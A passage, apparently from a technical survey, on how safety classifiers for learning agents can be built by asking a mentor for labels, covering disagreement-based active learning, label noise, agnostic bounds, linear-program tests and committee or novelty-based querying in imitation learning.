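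This agent does not flag every action that might be wrong, so it does not meet the KWIK standard. It does address Christiano's concern about catastrophes, because the bound applies to the total extra risk over all T steps, not the average per step. But the total is zero only in the limit, and it is measured against a mentor who may also cause a catastrophe.

### Earning a reward where mistakes are permanent

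An agent can avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful, so Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) ask whether the same agent also earns a good reward. Their paper is *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, also listed as *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. The agent's actions now affect which states come next, sometimes permanently, and nobody resets it. They give the example of an agent that must choose between two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It cannot learn which is which by trying them, so it needs prior knowledge or help.

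They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. They prove that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in their sense also brings the average gap per step to zero, while asking questions on a vanishing share of steps. Safety alone would not imply this, since a robot that stands still may be safe but earn little reward. The result holds because their definition of avoiding catastrophe is so demanding: the agent never observes the payoffs, so its behaviour cannot depend on them, and its guarantee has to hold for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. They can therefore choose payoff functions suited to reward and use them to limit the losses from ending up in worse states and from choosing worse actions. Besides local generalization, the result requires that copying the mentor's action from a nearby state change the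 probabilities of the next state only slightly.

The mentor replaces the fallback policy that SABRE requires. A car in fast traffic has no harmless action to fall back on, but it can hand control to a backup driver. That driver has to be ready at every moment, because the theorem limits how often the car asks for help but does not predict when it will ask.

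## What if some labels are wrong, or no candidate function is right?

Suppose moving forward in the robot's corridor is safe only up to 0.5, but the owner mistakenly labels the move "safe" in a photograph taken at 0.9. That label removes every threshold below 0.9, including the true one. Under every remaining threshold, moving forward is safe up to 0.9, so the learner certifies the move as safe between 0.5 and 0.9, a stretch covering 40% of the corridor where it is actually unsafe.

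More labels do not help CAL, because it asks only where the survivors disagree, which is now beyond 0.9. The owner correctly answers "unsafe" each time, and the version space narrows toward a threshold of 0.9. CAL never asks about 0.7 because it treats that label as redundant, although a correct answer there would contradict every survivor. The version space also never becomes empty, because CAL requests a label only when each possible answer fits some survivor. A passive learner would notice the problem quickly, since about 40 of its first 100 random labels would contradict the label at 0.9.

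The opposite mistake reduces reward but not safety. If the owner labels a safe move at 0.1 "unsafe", the robot stays near the far wall permanently.

A wrong label does the most damage early. With CAL, the owner labels only states in the disagreement region, so a wrong label can cause errors only in the part of the corridor that was still in doubt. By the 1,000th random draw, that part averages at most 0.2% of positions. But about half of the 19 labels come in the first 100 draws, and an owner who mislabels 1% of photographs has about a 17% chance of getting at least one of the 19 wrong.

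If the owner's mistakes are independent, asking each question three times and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of a wrong answer from 1% to 0.03%. For all 19 questions, this takes 57 labels and reduces the chance of any wrong answer to about 0.6%. Repetition doesn't help if the owner misjudges the same photograph every time, for instance because a grey cord is invisible on a grey floor.

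### Correct labels and the wrong class

The same failure can happen when every label is correct. Suppose the stairs make moving forward unsafe beyond 0.7, and a cord also makes it unsafe between 0.30 and 0.35. No threshold describes this corridor. If the owner's first label is a correct "safe" at 0.6, all the surviving thresholds let the robot drive over the cord, so CAL never requests a label there. If the first label is a correct "unsafe" at 0.32, the robot never learns that moving forward is safe between 0.35 and 0.7.

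This is a major limitation of SABRE, since Bennett and colleagues assume that F contains f*.

Learning theorists call a problem agnostic when the learner makes no assumption about where the labels come from. A candidate's error is then the probability that it differs from the owner's label on a random state, and ν is the lowest error of any candidate in F. The learner tries to find a candidate with error at most ν + ε.

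A true function outside the class can make learning as hard as random noise does. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study passive learning when each state has one fixed, correct label but F may not contain the rule behind those labels. In their hard example, each candidate must give the same label to every state in a large set, while slightly more than half of the true labels there are of one kind. To a learner restricted to these candidates, the labels look like tosses of a slightly biased coin. When two candidates can differ on infinitely many states, learning some classes of VC dimension d takes on the order of d/ε² labels, as many as with arbitrary noise.

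The learner needs fewer labels if any two candidates differ on at most K states. Ben-David and colleagues show that the number of labels then grows as K^(1/3)/ε, apart from logarithms and factors that depend on d and δ. For thresholds on 1,000 positions, K is 1,000 and K^(1/3) is 10. Their learner achieves this by memorizing the labels it has received as well as fitting a rule to them. A robot with a reliable owner could do the same, because a correct label still gives the right answer for its own state even if no candidate is right.

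### Removing a candidate only on strong evidence

A learner can tolerate errors by keeping a candidate that contradicts some labels and removing it only when its error is, beyond reasonable statistical doubt, higher than the best candidate's. According to Hanneke, the first real progress came with A² (for "agnostic active"), which Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford published in 2006. It starts with all of F and works in rounds:

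1. Draw states, discard those on which all survivors agree, and ask the owner about a batch of the rest.
2. Compute each survivor's error rate on these labels, with an upper and a lower confidence bound.
3. Remove every survivor whose lower bound is above the smallest upper bound.
4. If the disagreement region still has more than half the probability it had at the start of the round, add a larger batch and return to step 2. Otherwise, begin a new round in the smaller region with fresh labels.
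5. Stop when the region's probability, multiplied by the gap between the smallest upper bound and the smallest lower bound, is at most ε. Return the survivor with the smallest upper bound.

Surviving candidates can be compared fairly on the disagreement region alone, even though a candidate could do badly there and well elsewhere. Outside the region, all survivors give the same labels and so make the same mistakes. The difference between two survivors' error rates over all states is therefore the difference between their error rates inside the region, multiplied by the region's probability.

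Suppose the corridor's true threshold is 0.5 and the owner mislabels 5% of photographs at random. The threshold at 0.5 then has an error of 5%. A threshold at distance r from it has an error of 5% plus 0.9r, because it disagrees with 95% of the owner's labels between the two thresholds instead of 5%. If the first batch is large enough for confidence bounds of 5 percentage points on either side, the smallest upper bound is about 10%. A² therefore keeps every threshold whose observed error is up to about 15%, which are those between 0.39 and 0.61. The wrong label at 0.9 does no special harm, since it adds one mistake to the count of every threshold below 0.9 and the 5% already includes such mistakes.

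The disagreement region now covers 22% of the corridor. A second batch of the same size, drawn entirely from this region, reduces it to about 5%, and a third reduces it to about 1%. For ε = 0.01, A² can stop after the third batch. Random mistakes at a constant rate therefore increase the number of labels needed in each round but preserve the exponential saving in labels. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford originally showed that A² needs fewer labels than the known bounds for passive learning on thresholds, and on half-spaces through the origin with uniformly distributed states.

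### Simpler and more selective successors

A² must track every surviving candidate and its confidence bounds. In 2007, Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni avoided this by running an ordinary learning program twice for each new state. One run looks for the candidate with the fewest mistakes on the labels so far among those that label the state safe, and the other does the same among those that label it unsafe. If one of these two candidates makes clearly fewer mistakes than the other, the learner infers that candidate's label. Otherwise it asks the owner.

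For example, suppose the learner has labels for 100 random positions, all correct except the one at 0.9. The best threshold that forbids the move at 0.7 makes one mistake, and the best that permits it makes about 21. If the learner requires a margin of 10 mistakes to infer a label, it infers that the move at 0.7 is unsafe. At 0.51 the two counts differ by only about one mistake, so the learner requests a label.

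How fast the margin shrinks can determine whether the saving in labels is exponential. A general-purpose margin shrinks like 1/√n after n states, while one that takes account of low error rates can shrink almost like 1/n. At n = 10,000, 1/√n is 1% and 1/n is 0.01%. Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni use the second kind of margin. Their method never needs many more labels than passive learning, and Hanneke credits it with setting a new standard of computational simplicity.

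Other methods request labels at random. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009) have the learner request a label with some probability q and then count it 1/q times. If it requests labels for one in ten similar states, each of those labels counts as ten, which keeps the estimated error rates correct on average. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) uses the same weights in an algorithm that needs no version space, only a program that finds good candidates for weighted examples. The error estimates are also correct on average for rules outside F, so if the owner later points out the cord, the designer can switch from thresholds to a richer class and reuse the old labels. With CAL, the learner infers the labels of many states from the old class, and the designer could not reuse those.

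Huang and colleagues extended the random approach in 2015. Their learner solves an optimization problem to find the lowest query probabilities that still let it compare the best remaining candidates accurately. It can therefore skip many states inside the disagreement region, whereas A² might ask about any of them. In their experiments on a wide range of datasets, active learning usually did better than passive learning, but the gain depended on how carefully they tuned the algorithm.

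These methods are generally hard to tune. Katz-Samuels, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* that the theoretical confidence bounds are too loose for practical use, so implementations replace them with a constant that is hard to set. This is serious for a safety classifier because the guarantees depend on those bounds. If the constant is too small, the learner can discard the true function on weak evidence, as CAL does after one wrong label.

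### The price of noise

Noise is hardest to learn from when it is concentrated in one place. Suppose that every candidate labels a certain 10% of states either all safe or all unsafe, and that the owner's labels there are split 55% to 45%. The candidates that choose the majority label have an error of 4.5%, and those that choose the minority label have an error of 5.5%. A learner needs about 270 labels from these states to identify the majority label with 95% confidence. An active learner can request all of its labels there, but only about a tenth of a passive learner's labels come from these states, so it needs about 2,700.

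In general, the difficult set can have a probability of about 2ν, and its labels can lean by about ε/ν. Detecting that lean takes on the order of ν²/ε² labels. If the set consists of d parts that the candidates can label independently, the learner must detect the lean in each part, which takes on the order of dν²/ε² labels in total. Every active learner needs at least this order of labels in the worst case. The corresponding term for passive learning is dν/ε², which is larger by a factor of 1/ν.

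Early general bounds for active learning multiplied the unavoidable term by the disagreement coefficient θ or its square. The table shows the leading terms for d = 10, ν = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and θ = 10, without constants and logarithms.

| | Leading term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable for any active learner | dν²/ε² | 250 |
| Bound for Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni's method | θdν²/ε² | 2,500 |
| Passive learning | dν/ε² | 5,000 |
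| Bound for A² | θ²dν²/ε² | 25,000 |

The coefficient θ appears in the bound because noise stops the disagreement region from shrinking. Wherever a candidate differs from the best one, exactly one of them contradicts the owner's label. A candidate with error at most ν + γ can therefore differ from the best candidate, whose error is ν, on up to a fraction 2ν + γ of states, and the 2ν remains however small γ is. Together, such candidates may disagree on a fraction θ(2ν + γ) of states. With θ = 10 and ν = 0.05, this is the entire space, so the theory no longer guarantees that the region shrinks. Once θ reaches 1/ν, which is 20 here, even a bound with a single factor of θ is no better than the bound for passive learning.

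Milder noise requires fewer labels. If F contains f* and every label is wrong with probability at most β, for some β below one half, the noise is called bounded or Massart noise. The owner who makes random mistakes 5% of the time is an example. Hanneke and Yang find that, under this noise, active learning improves on passive learning in the worst case, ignoring logarithmic factors, when the star number is much smaller than (1 − 2β)d/ε. With correct labels, the limit is d/ε. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the limit falls from 1,000 with correct labels to 200 with labels that are wrong up to 40% of the time. Thresholds have a star number of 2, which is far below both limits.

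### Removing θ from the leading term

Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, avoid the disagreement coefficient by comparing their algorithm with the best possible one for the same class and distribution. If any algorithm can reach an error within a constant factor of ν using m* labels, theirs does so with on the order of m* · log|F|. They also prove that improving on this logarithmic overhead is NP-hard in general, so a fast algorithm that does better is unlikely to exist. Their work follows Dasgupta's splitting approach. With 100 candidates the overhead is a factor of about 5, before constants. For an infinite class it is infinite, so a designer would first have to replace the class with a finite list. The target is also weaker than ν + ε. If ν is 5%, for example, an error of three times ν is 15%, which may be too high to be useful.

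Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, settled whether the extra factor is necessary. He determines the best possible leading term for every class and gives an algorithm that achieves it. This term contains neither θ nor any substitute for it, and equals the passive term multiplied by a factor proportional to ν. The reduction from 5,000 labels to 250 in the example above is therefore possible for every class, up to constants.

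The algorithm still depends on disagreement, but uses it to locate noise. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes its strategy as isolating the regions that contribute most of the variance, and uses a similar strategy for passive learning. (Under Tsybakov noise, labels may be arbitrarily close to coin flips, but only on rare states.) The paper's passive learning algorithm, MERIT, first narrows the class to candidates with nearly the lowest error. It then looks for two of these that have almost the same error but differ on a comparatively large set of states, sets those states aside, and repeats the search until no such pair is left. On the remaining states, any candidate that differs much from the best one also has a clearly higher error, so choosing between candidates is easy. MERIT then repeats this process on the states it set aside, tolerating more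 noise each time, and finally returns a candidate that does well in every part.

If two candidates both have errors close to ν, the states on which they differ have a total probability of at most about 2ν, because one of the two is wrong at each of them. In the earlier example, these are the 10% of states with 55–45 labels. A² can use its labels on every state where any two survivors disagree, and that set may be θ times as large. An algorithm that finds the noisy states can concentrate its labels there, provided the proof also bounds the combined probability of several such sets.

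The word "always" in Hanneke's title refers to problems with errors, and his theorem concerns the leading term. If ν = 0, that term disappears, but the learner still needs labels because Hanneke and Yang's lower bound for correct labels still applies to the other terms. For half-spaces or a corridor with a hidden hole, that bound is about 100 labels at ε = 0.01. When ν is also 0.01 and d is 10, the leading term is only 10, so searching for rare unsafe states takes far more labels than dealing with the noise, and the new theorem does not make that search any easier.

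A bound on labels also does not limit computing time. Like Dasgupta's splitting algorithm, which is intractable, MERIT searches for pairs of candidates. A list of 100 candidates has only 4,950 pairs to check, but a large or infinite class would require some shortcut. Until someone implements and tests Hanneke's algorithm, his result is best read as showing how few labels are enough in principle.

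### Abstaining on ambiguous states

Many of the extra labels that noise requires go to deciding questions that hardly matter. If the labels for some set of states split 51 to 49, finding the majority takes about 6,800 labels, and the majority label will still be wrong 49% of the time. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) lets the learner decline to answer, for a penalty slightly smaller than the expected penalty for a random guess.

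Suppose abstaining counts as 0.4 of a mistake. If between 40% and 60% of the labels for a state are "unsafe", even the best possible answer is wrong at least 40% of the time, so abstaining is no worse than answering. The learner can stop requesting labels once it has established that the proportion lies in this range, without finding out which side of 50% it is on. The paper proves that this reduces the number of labels exponentially, compared both with passive learning and with active learning that must always answer. Its algorithm abstains only where the labels are close to evenly split. It also avoids the common fault of continuing to request labels for noisy states because the uncertainty there never goes away. An extension covers the case where no candidate function is right.

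*Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* (2014) presents a way to choose which labels to request, based on a predictor that may abstain but guarantees a low error on the states where it answers. Because the predictor is allowed a small amount of error, it can answer on some states where the surviving candidates disagree, so the learner does not have to request labels for all of them. When the labels are correct, no other predictor with the same guarantee abstains less often.

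Both kinds of abstention differ from El-Yaniv and Wiener's, in which the learner answers only when it cannot be wrong. An abstention penalty of 0.4 of a mistake might suit a photo-sorting program. For a robot at the top of the stairs, stopping is much less bad than 0.4 of a fall, so the robot should also stop at states where, say, 30% of the labels are "unsafe". The penalty in the theorem would not make it do so.

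### Is a low average error enough for safety?

CAL's certified verdicts are always right under its assumptions. The methods in this section instead guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the rule they return has an error of at most ν + ε (or a similar total that penalizes abstentions). This guarantee bounds the average error over states but does not identify the states where the errors occur. How a designer can use this guarantee depends on where the errors come from.

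The most favourable case is when the owner's labelling errors are random and F still contains f*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the confidence bounds hold and A² never removes f*. Any prediction shared by all the remaining functions is then correct, at every state simultaneously, because f* is one of them. This guarantee resembles SafeOpt's and would be good enough for many applications, provided the agent acts only on these shared predictions and not on the single function that A² returns.

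Systematic mistakes are worse. If the owner never sees the grey cord, the learner will find a rule that agrees with the owner's labels and will drive over the cord. The labels contain no sign of the problem, so neither more labels nor a better algorithm can reveal it.

If the class does not contain f*, the rule with the lowest error can still be dangerous. In the corridor with a visible cord from 0.30 to 0.35 and stairs at 0.7, the threshold at 0.7 has an error of 5%. The threshold at 0.3 keeps the robot away from the cord but has an error of 35%, because it forbids all the safe moves between the cord and the stairs. An agnostic learner correctly returns a threshold close to 0.7, and the robot then hits the cord every time it drives down the corridor. One remedy is to give more weight to the mistake of labelling an unsafe move "safe". If that mistake counts more than seven times as much as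 the opposite one, the threshold at 0.3 becomes the better choice. The importance-weighting scheme of Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford allows general loss functions, but someone still has to decide how much worse a fall is than a dirty carpet.

Even a small average error can be too large for an agent that acts many times. If the agent has a 0.1% chance at each of 200 steps of taking an unsafe action misclassified as safe, the chance of at least one such action per episode can be as high as 20%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require an error of no more than 0.005% per step. The average also applies only to the states that supplied the labels. A policy that maximizes reward may visit very different states, and if unsafe shortcuts save time, maximizing reward can favor the ones the classifier mislabels as safe.

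A designer can at least test the assumptions by requesting labels for some states that the learner has already certified as safe. CAL never requests these labels, but only they can contradict the version space. In the example with the wrong label at 0.9, 44% of the certified positions are unsafe, so labelling five of them at random would expose the mistake with 95% probability. Rarer failures, such as the hole in the corridor, take more labels to find. However many times the owner answers "safe", there could still be a cord that the owner cannot see.

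## How is the disagreement region computed, and does the method work with neural networks?

To run CAL or SABRE, a program must decide whether any two surviving candidates disagree about a given state and action. It cannot list the survivors if there are infinitely many, but it only has to find two of them. A pair (s, a) is in the disagreement region exactly when F contains both

- a candidate that fits all the labels so far and labels (s, a) safe, and
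- a candidate that fits all the labels so far and labels (s, a) unsafe.

The test therefore consists of two fitting problems. The program adds (s, a) to its data with the label "safe" and looks for a perfect fit, then does the same with "unsafe". In the realizable case at least one attempt succeeds, because f* fits the data when (s, a) has its correct label. If only one succeeds, its label is certified.

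For rectangles, a person can run the test by hand. A point is certified safe if it lies inside the smallest rectangle containing all the points labeled safe. Otherwise, the test stretches that rectangle just enough to include the new point. If the larger rectangle contains a point labeled unsafe, the new point is certified unsafe; otherwise, it is in doubt.

### Two linear programs

In SABRE's test, each candidate had a list of weights w and an offset b, and labelled a pair with safety features φ(s, a) safe if w·φ(s, a) + b was positive. The appendix by Bennett and colleagues turns the two fitting problems into two linear programs, which are problems of maximizing or minimizing a linear expression under linear constraints. Let yᵢ be +1 if label i is "safe" and −1 if it is "unsafe". The programs compute

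c_max = the largest possible value of w·φ(s, a) + b,

c_min = the smallest possible value of w·φ(s, a) + b,

over all w and b that satisfy

yᵢ (w·φ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + b) ≥ 0 for every label i,

with b and every entry of w between −1 and 1. These limits only keep the values from growing forever. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes none of the labels a candidate gives.

The pair is in the disagreement region if c_max > 0 and c_min < 0. The constraints also admit candidates whose value at a labelled pair is exactly zero, and these don't strictly fit the label. They don't affect the test as long as f* has a non-zero value at every labelled pair. If c_min < 0, mixing a little of f* into the minimizing candidate gives one that fits every label strictly and still labels the new pair unsafe. The same argument works for c_max.

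The appendix prints a looser rule, which also counts a pair as disputed when one of the two values is zero and the other is not. Setting w = 0 and b = 0 always satisfies the constraints and gives the value 0, so c_max is never negative and c_min is never positive. This rule would therefore put nearly every pair in the region, including pairs the owner has already labelled. SABRE requested labels for very few of the pairs it encountered, so its code presumably used a stricter rule.

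Suppose there are two features, the thickness of the carpet and the height of the ledge ahead, both in centimetres. The owner has labelled the move safe at (0, 0) and (2, 0) and unsafe at (0, 2). These labels give the constraints b ≥ 0, 2w₁ + b ≥ 0 and 2w₂ + b ≤ 0.

| Carpet, ledge | Expression | c_max | c_min | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | w₁ + b | 2 | 0 | certified safe |
| (0, 4) | 4w₂ + b | 0 | −4 | certified unsafe |
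| (1, 1) | w₁ + w₂ + b | 1.5 | −1 | in doubt |
| (2, 4) | 2w₁ + 4w₂ + b | 2 | −4 | in doubt |

In the first row, neither b nor 2w₁ + b can be negative, so their average, w₁ + b, can't be negative either. In the third row, the rules "safe if the ledge is below 0.5 cm" and "safe if the ledge is below 1.5 cm" both fit the labels but disagree.

The last row is surprising, because a 4 cm ledge is certified unsafe on a bare floor but not on a thick carpet. This happens because the class contains rules, consistent with all the labels, under which carpet makes ledges safer. A designer who knows that neither feature makes a move safer can add the constraints w₁ ≤ 0 and w₂ ≤ 0. Then c_max falls to 0 at (2, 4), and the robot no longer has to ask about that move.

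The method takes little computation. SABRE ran for 7,000 episodes of five steps each, with three actions to test at each step besides the known safe one. That makes 105,000 tests, or 210,000 linear programs at two per test. Each program needs one constraint per requested label, because inferred labels add no information, and only about 280 labels were requested.

### Classes that make the test hard

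Linear programs work here because every label gives one linear constraint. Suppose instead that a move is safe exactly when it respects two linear limits, one for grip and one for ledges. A "safe" label then gives two linear constraints, one for each limit. An "unsafe" label means that the move breaks at least one limit, but doesn't show which. A program can try every way of assigning the unsafe labels to the two limits and solve a linear program for each, but 30 unsafe labels can be assigned in about a billion ways. No shortcut is likely to work in general, because fitting two linear limits is NP-hard when the number of features can grow.

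Programs often handle such problems with a search that usually finds a good fit but can miss one. Neural network training works this way, starting from random weights and adjusting them step by step to reduce mistakes. If training finds a network that fits all the labels and classifies a new state as unsafe, that state isn't certified safe. If it finds none, such a network may still exist, so an agent that treated the failed search as a certificate could take an unsafe action even when F contains f* and every label is correct.

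### A network that can fit anything

Better training would not make the method work, because the fits usually do exist. If a network is large enough to fit any labels on the states collected so far plus one more, the labels reveal no more than they would if f* could be any function. Every unlabelled state is then in the disagreement region, so CAL queries all of them.

Zhu quotes bounds on the VC dimension of networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a network with W adjustable weights in L layers, the VC dimension is at least on the order of W·L·log(W/L) and at most on the order of W·L·log W.

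These numbers are large even for tiny networks. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) used networks with hidden layers of 64, 64, 32 and 32 units to balance a simulated pendulum. With two inputs and one output, each network has 7,521 weights in five layers. Leaving out constants, its VC dimension is a few hundred thousand. For d = 300,000 and an error of 1%, the bound by Blumer and colleagues is about 2.5 billion labels. An ordinary image classifier has more than a thousand times as many weights.

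In practice, networks learn from far fewer labels than that, because training tends to find well-behaved networks among those that fit the labels, and a user needs only one. The version space contains every network that fits, including absurd ones that classify a single carpet square as deadly. Networks are useful because training tends to avoid these, and a test based on the whole version space does not account for that.

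This problem applies to the safety function, not the policy. In SABRE's test, only the policy was a neural network, and it had two layers. A designer can use as large a network as the task needs to choose actions, provided a simpler rule determines which actions are allowed.

One compromise is to have a pretrained network turn each photograph into a fixed list of numbers and to learn a linear safety function on that list. The two linear programs then give an exact test again. But if the list has 512 numbers, linear rules have VC dimension 513, and CAL asks about each of the first 513 states it draws unless those states are affinely dependent. The certificates also depend on a new assumption, that some linear function of these numbers separates the safe moves from the unsafe ones. If the pretrained network gives a grey cord and a grey floor nearly the same numbers, there may be no such function.

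### What theory can promise for networks

Zhu's thesis offers a way around the large VC dimension by choosing the size of the network to suit the accuracy the designer wants. According to Zhu, one of the two earlier theoretical attempts handled only noiseless labels on uniformly distributed points on a line, and the other could give bounds that guarantee nothing.

Let η(x) be the probability that the owner labels state x safe. Zhu assumes that η is smooth, with derivatives up to order α of size at most 1. He also assumes Tsybakov noise, which here means η is within τ of one half for at most a fraction c·τ^β of states. For a target ε, his algorithm, NeuralCAL, uses a network architecture just large enough that some setting of its weights comes within about ε of the lowest possible error. It then eliminates networks in rounds, much as A² eliminates candidates.

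If a state has n coordinates, the number of labels is on the order of

θ · (1/ε)^((n + 2α)/(α + αβ)),

apart from logarithms. Passive learning needs on the order of (1/ε)^((n + 2α + αβ)/(α + αβ)). Dividing one by the other, NeuralCAL saves a factor of (1/ε)^(β/(1 + β)) / θ.

With α = 2, β = 1 and ε = 1%, passive learning needs about 10,000 labels for two coordinates and 100 million for ten. NeuralCAL needs about 1,000θ labels for two coordinates and 10 million θ for ten. At this accuracy θ can be anything from 1 to 10, and if it is 10, NeuralCAL needs about as many labels as passive learning. Zhu identifies some conditions that keep θ small but leaves a full study of θ for neural networks to future work. The guarantee is "near-optimal" because no learner can do better under the same assumptions, apart from θ and logarithmic factors. For ten coordinates, even the smallest possible number of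 labels is far more than an owner could supply.

The figures are much smaller if the function resembles a ReLU network with one hidden layer and limited weights, a case Zhu also considers. The exponent is then (4n + 6)/((1 + β)(n + 3)), which stays below 4/(1 + β) for any number of coordinates. For ten coordinates, the 10 million falls to about 3,500, again multiplied by θ. However, nobody can check from a robot's photographs whether its safety function belongs to this family.

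A second algorithm, NeuralCAL++, applies the earlier idea of abstaining for a penalty to neural networks, counting each abstention as 1/2 − γ of a mistake. It uses the range of values that the surviving networks give for η(x) to decide whether to ask for a label or abstain. The number of labels it needs then grows only as a power of log(1/ε), with no assumption about noise. But this number also depends on γ, and Zhu proves that any learner may need exponentially many labels in the number of coordinates n, even if η comes from a single ReLU unit. If the requirement were (1/γ)^(n/2), for example, γ = 0.05 and n = 10 would mean 3.2 million labels.

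NeuralCAL++ runs efficiently if a program can find the best-fitting network for weighted data. Zhu suggests approximating that step by gradient descent, but the approximation has the same weakness as the failed search above.

Both algorithms limit an average error, but neither certifies individual states. They assume only that some network comes close to the best rule, not that it matches the rule everywhere, so the surviving networks can all agree on a state and still be wrong about it.

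### Asking a committee

Most practical methods replace the version space with a small sample of it. In query by committee, a learner trains several models from the same set of labels and requests labels for states where their predictions differ. The models might start from different random weights or each be trained on only part of the data.

If two committee members fit every label and disagree about a state, that state is in the disagreement region, so asking about it is always useful. A state can also be in the region when all the members agree, because other hypotheses that fit the labels, but that nobody trained, may disagree about it. The committee can therefore err only by treating doubtful states as settled, which is the dangerous kind of error.

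In the corridor with a safe label at 0.3 and an unsafe one at 0.8, networks trained the same way tend to put the threshold near the middle. Suppose five of them have thresholds between 0.53 and 0.57. They disagree on 4% of the corridor, while the true disagreement region covers 50%. A robot that enters any spot all five classify as safe can fall down the stairs, like the earlier learner that picked the midpoint.

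More labels would correct this mistake, since one at 0.55 would lower all five thresholds. The hole in the corridor is a worse problem, because after 20 "safe" labels and no unsafe one, every member will probably classify the whole corridor as safe, and the committee will request no more labels. It uses far fewer labels than CAL needs to find a small hole, but only because it doesn't search for one. Adding members doesn't help if they all learn from the same data in the same way.

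**Committees in imitation learning.** Robotics researchers have used this idea to decide when an expert should take over from a robot that learns by copying. In DAgger, the basic method, the expert gives the right action for every state the learner visits, and the learner retrains on the enlarged data. SafeDAgger added a classifier that predicts when the learner's action would differ from the expert's by more than a set amount, and the expert acts in those states.

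Menda and colleagues argued that a single limit on this difference suits few situations. A steering error that is harmless in an open room can be fatal beside stairs, and in an unfamiliar state a learner may match the expert by chance. Their method, EnsembleDAgger, trains ten networks and lets the learner act only if the networks' average action is close to the expert's and their individual actions vary little.

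Menda and colleagues compared the two conditions on the pendulum, setting the limits so that each condition alone would let the learner act in the same share of states. Under the condition on variation, the learner could act in states near those in the training data. Under the condition on closeness to the expert, it could also act in scattered states where its action happened to be close to the expert's.

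The variation among networks here measures how unfamiliar a state is, so using it for safety requires a further assumption. Menda and colleagues explicitly assume that experts keep away from dangerous states, which makes unfamiliar states more likely to be dangerous. This assumption fails if the owner often drives the robot along the top step. The networks would then be trained on many examples from the top step and agree about it, so the learner would be free to act there with the same margin of error as anywhere else. The method also needs an expert who is ready to take control at any moment, whereas SABRE never requires this of the owner.

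**Committees of decision trees.** For some classes, a program can list the members instead of sampling them. *REALITrees* (Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) does this for sparse decision trees, which have few branches. Its method, REAL, finds every tree that performs almost as well as the best one (the Rashomon set). Many of these trees make almost the same predictions, so REAL weights each one according to its error on the labelled data. REAL learned faster than committees built by random variation, especially when the labels were moderately noisy.

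REAL's set of trees comes closest to the version space. It includes every tree in the chosen class that fits the labels well enough, so none is missed by chance. A wrong label does not eliminate the true function, because the set admits trees that make some mistakes. However, the set contains only sparse trees, and a tree needs several branches to enclose a small hazard on every side. REAL also weights the trees, which replaces unanimity with something like a vote, so a few trees that mark a small hazard count for little against thousands that do not. Nguyen and colleagues designed REAL to choose which labels to request, not which actions to allow, but a robot could use the same set more cautiously by refusing any action that even one tree forbids.

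### Asking about unfamiliar states

A learner can also ask about whatever looks new, without keeping any candidates. Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025) argue in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* that this suits imitation better than a committee. Committee members may disagree because several actions are equally good, such as passing a table on the left or on the right, and more labels do not resolve that disagreement.

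CRSAIL scores a state by its distance to the fifth-nearest state that the expert has already labelled, and asks for the expert's action if the score is above a limit R. To set R, the learner first runs its initial policy without asking anything and records the scores. It then chooses R so that a chosen fraction α of those scores exceed it. With 999 recorded states and α = 0.93, R is the 70th-lowest score, so the learner begins by asking about roughly 93% of the states it visits. As the expert labels more states, fewer of the states the learner visits score above R, so it asks less often. Like SABRE, CRSAIL asks only after an episode has ended.

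Firouzkouhi and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots, with 25 runs per task. The table gives the average number of questions it used as a percentage of the number DAgger used, and as a percentage of the number used by whichever earlier selective method needed the fewest.

| Task | Numbers describing a state | Compared with DAgger | Compared with the best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
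| Balancing a double pendulum | 9 | 3.4% | 34.7% |
| Pushing an object with an arm | 23 | 28.3% | 52.2% |
| Hopping on one leg | 11 | 36.7% | 132.9% |

CRSAIL reached the expert's level in every run of the first two tasks and in 24 of 25 runs of the third. It did worst on hopping, where the expert itself usually falls after a few hops. The expert's demonstrations there mix good states with bad ones, so being near them is weaker evidence that a state is good.

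The percentages overstate the saving because they leave out the 1,000 to 20,000 expert actions that every run started with. On the double pendulum with 10,000 initial actions, CRSAIL made 784 further expert queries on average and EnsembleDAgger made 1,318. With the initial actions included, CRSAIL used about 5% fewer labels. The difference was much greater with only 1,000 initial actions.

These robots are more complex than the environments in the tests of binary safety labels described earlier. But CRSAIL does not show that safety labels work at this scale, because its labels are the expert's actions. Nothing stops the learner from falling over during an episode either, which is harmless in a simulator.

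The rule for setting R comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that can guarantee how often new scores will stay below a limit. The guarantee requires that new states and recorded states be interchangeable. Firouzkouhi and colleagues point out that this condition fails in training, because the policy changes and successive states resemble each other, so they treat the guarantee as an ideal reference and α as a tunable parameter. On the pushing task, all runs succeeded with α at 0.91 or above, but only 60 to 80% did with α at 0.5.

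Even a valid guarantee would cover only how often the learner asks for labels. A novelty rule treats a state 1 mm past the top step as familiar, because it is about as close to the labelled states as a state 1 mm before the step. The rule would also prompt no question about a small hole among many labelled positions. Unlike a rule based on distance alone, SABRE's candidate class can represent two nearby states as differing in safety.

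### Experiments with deep active learning

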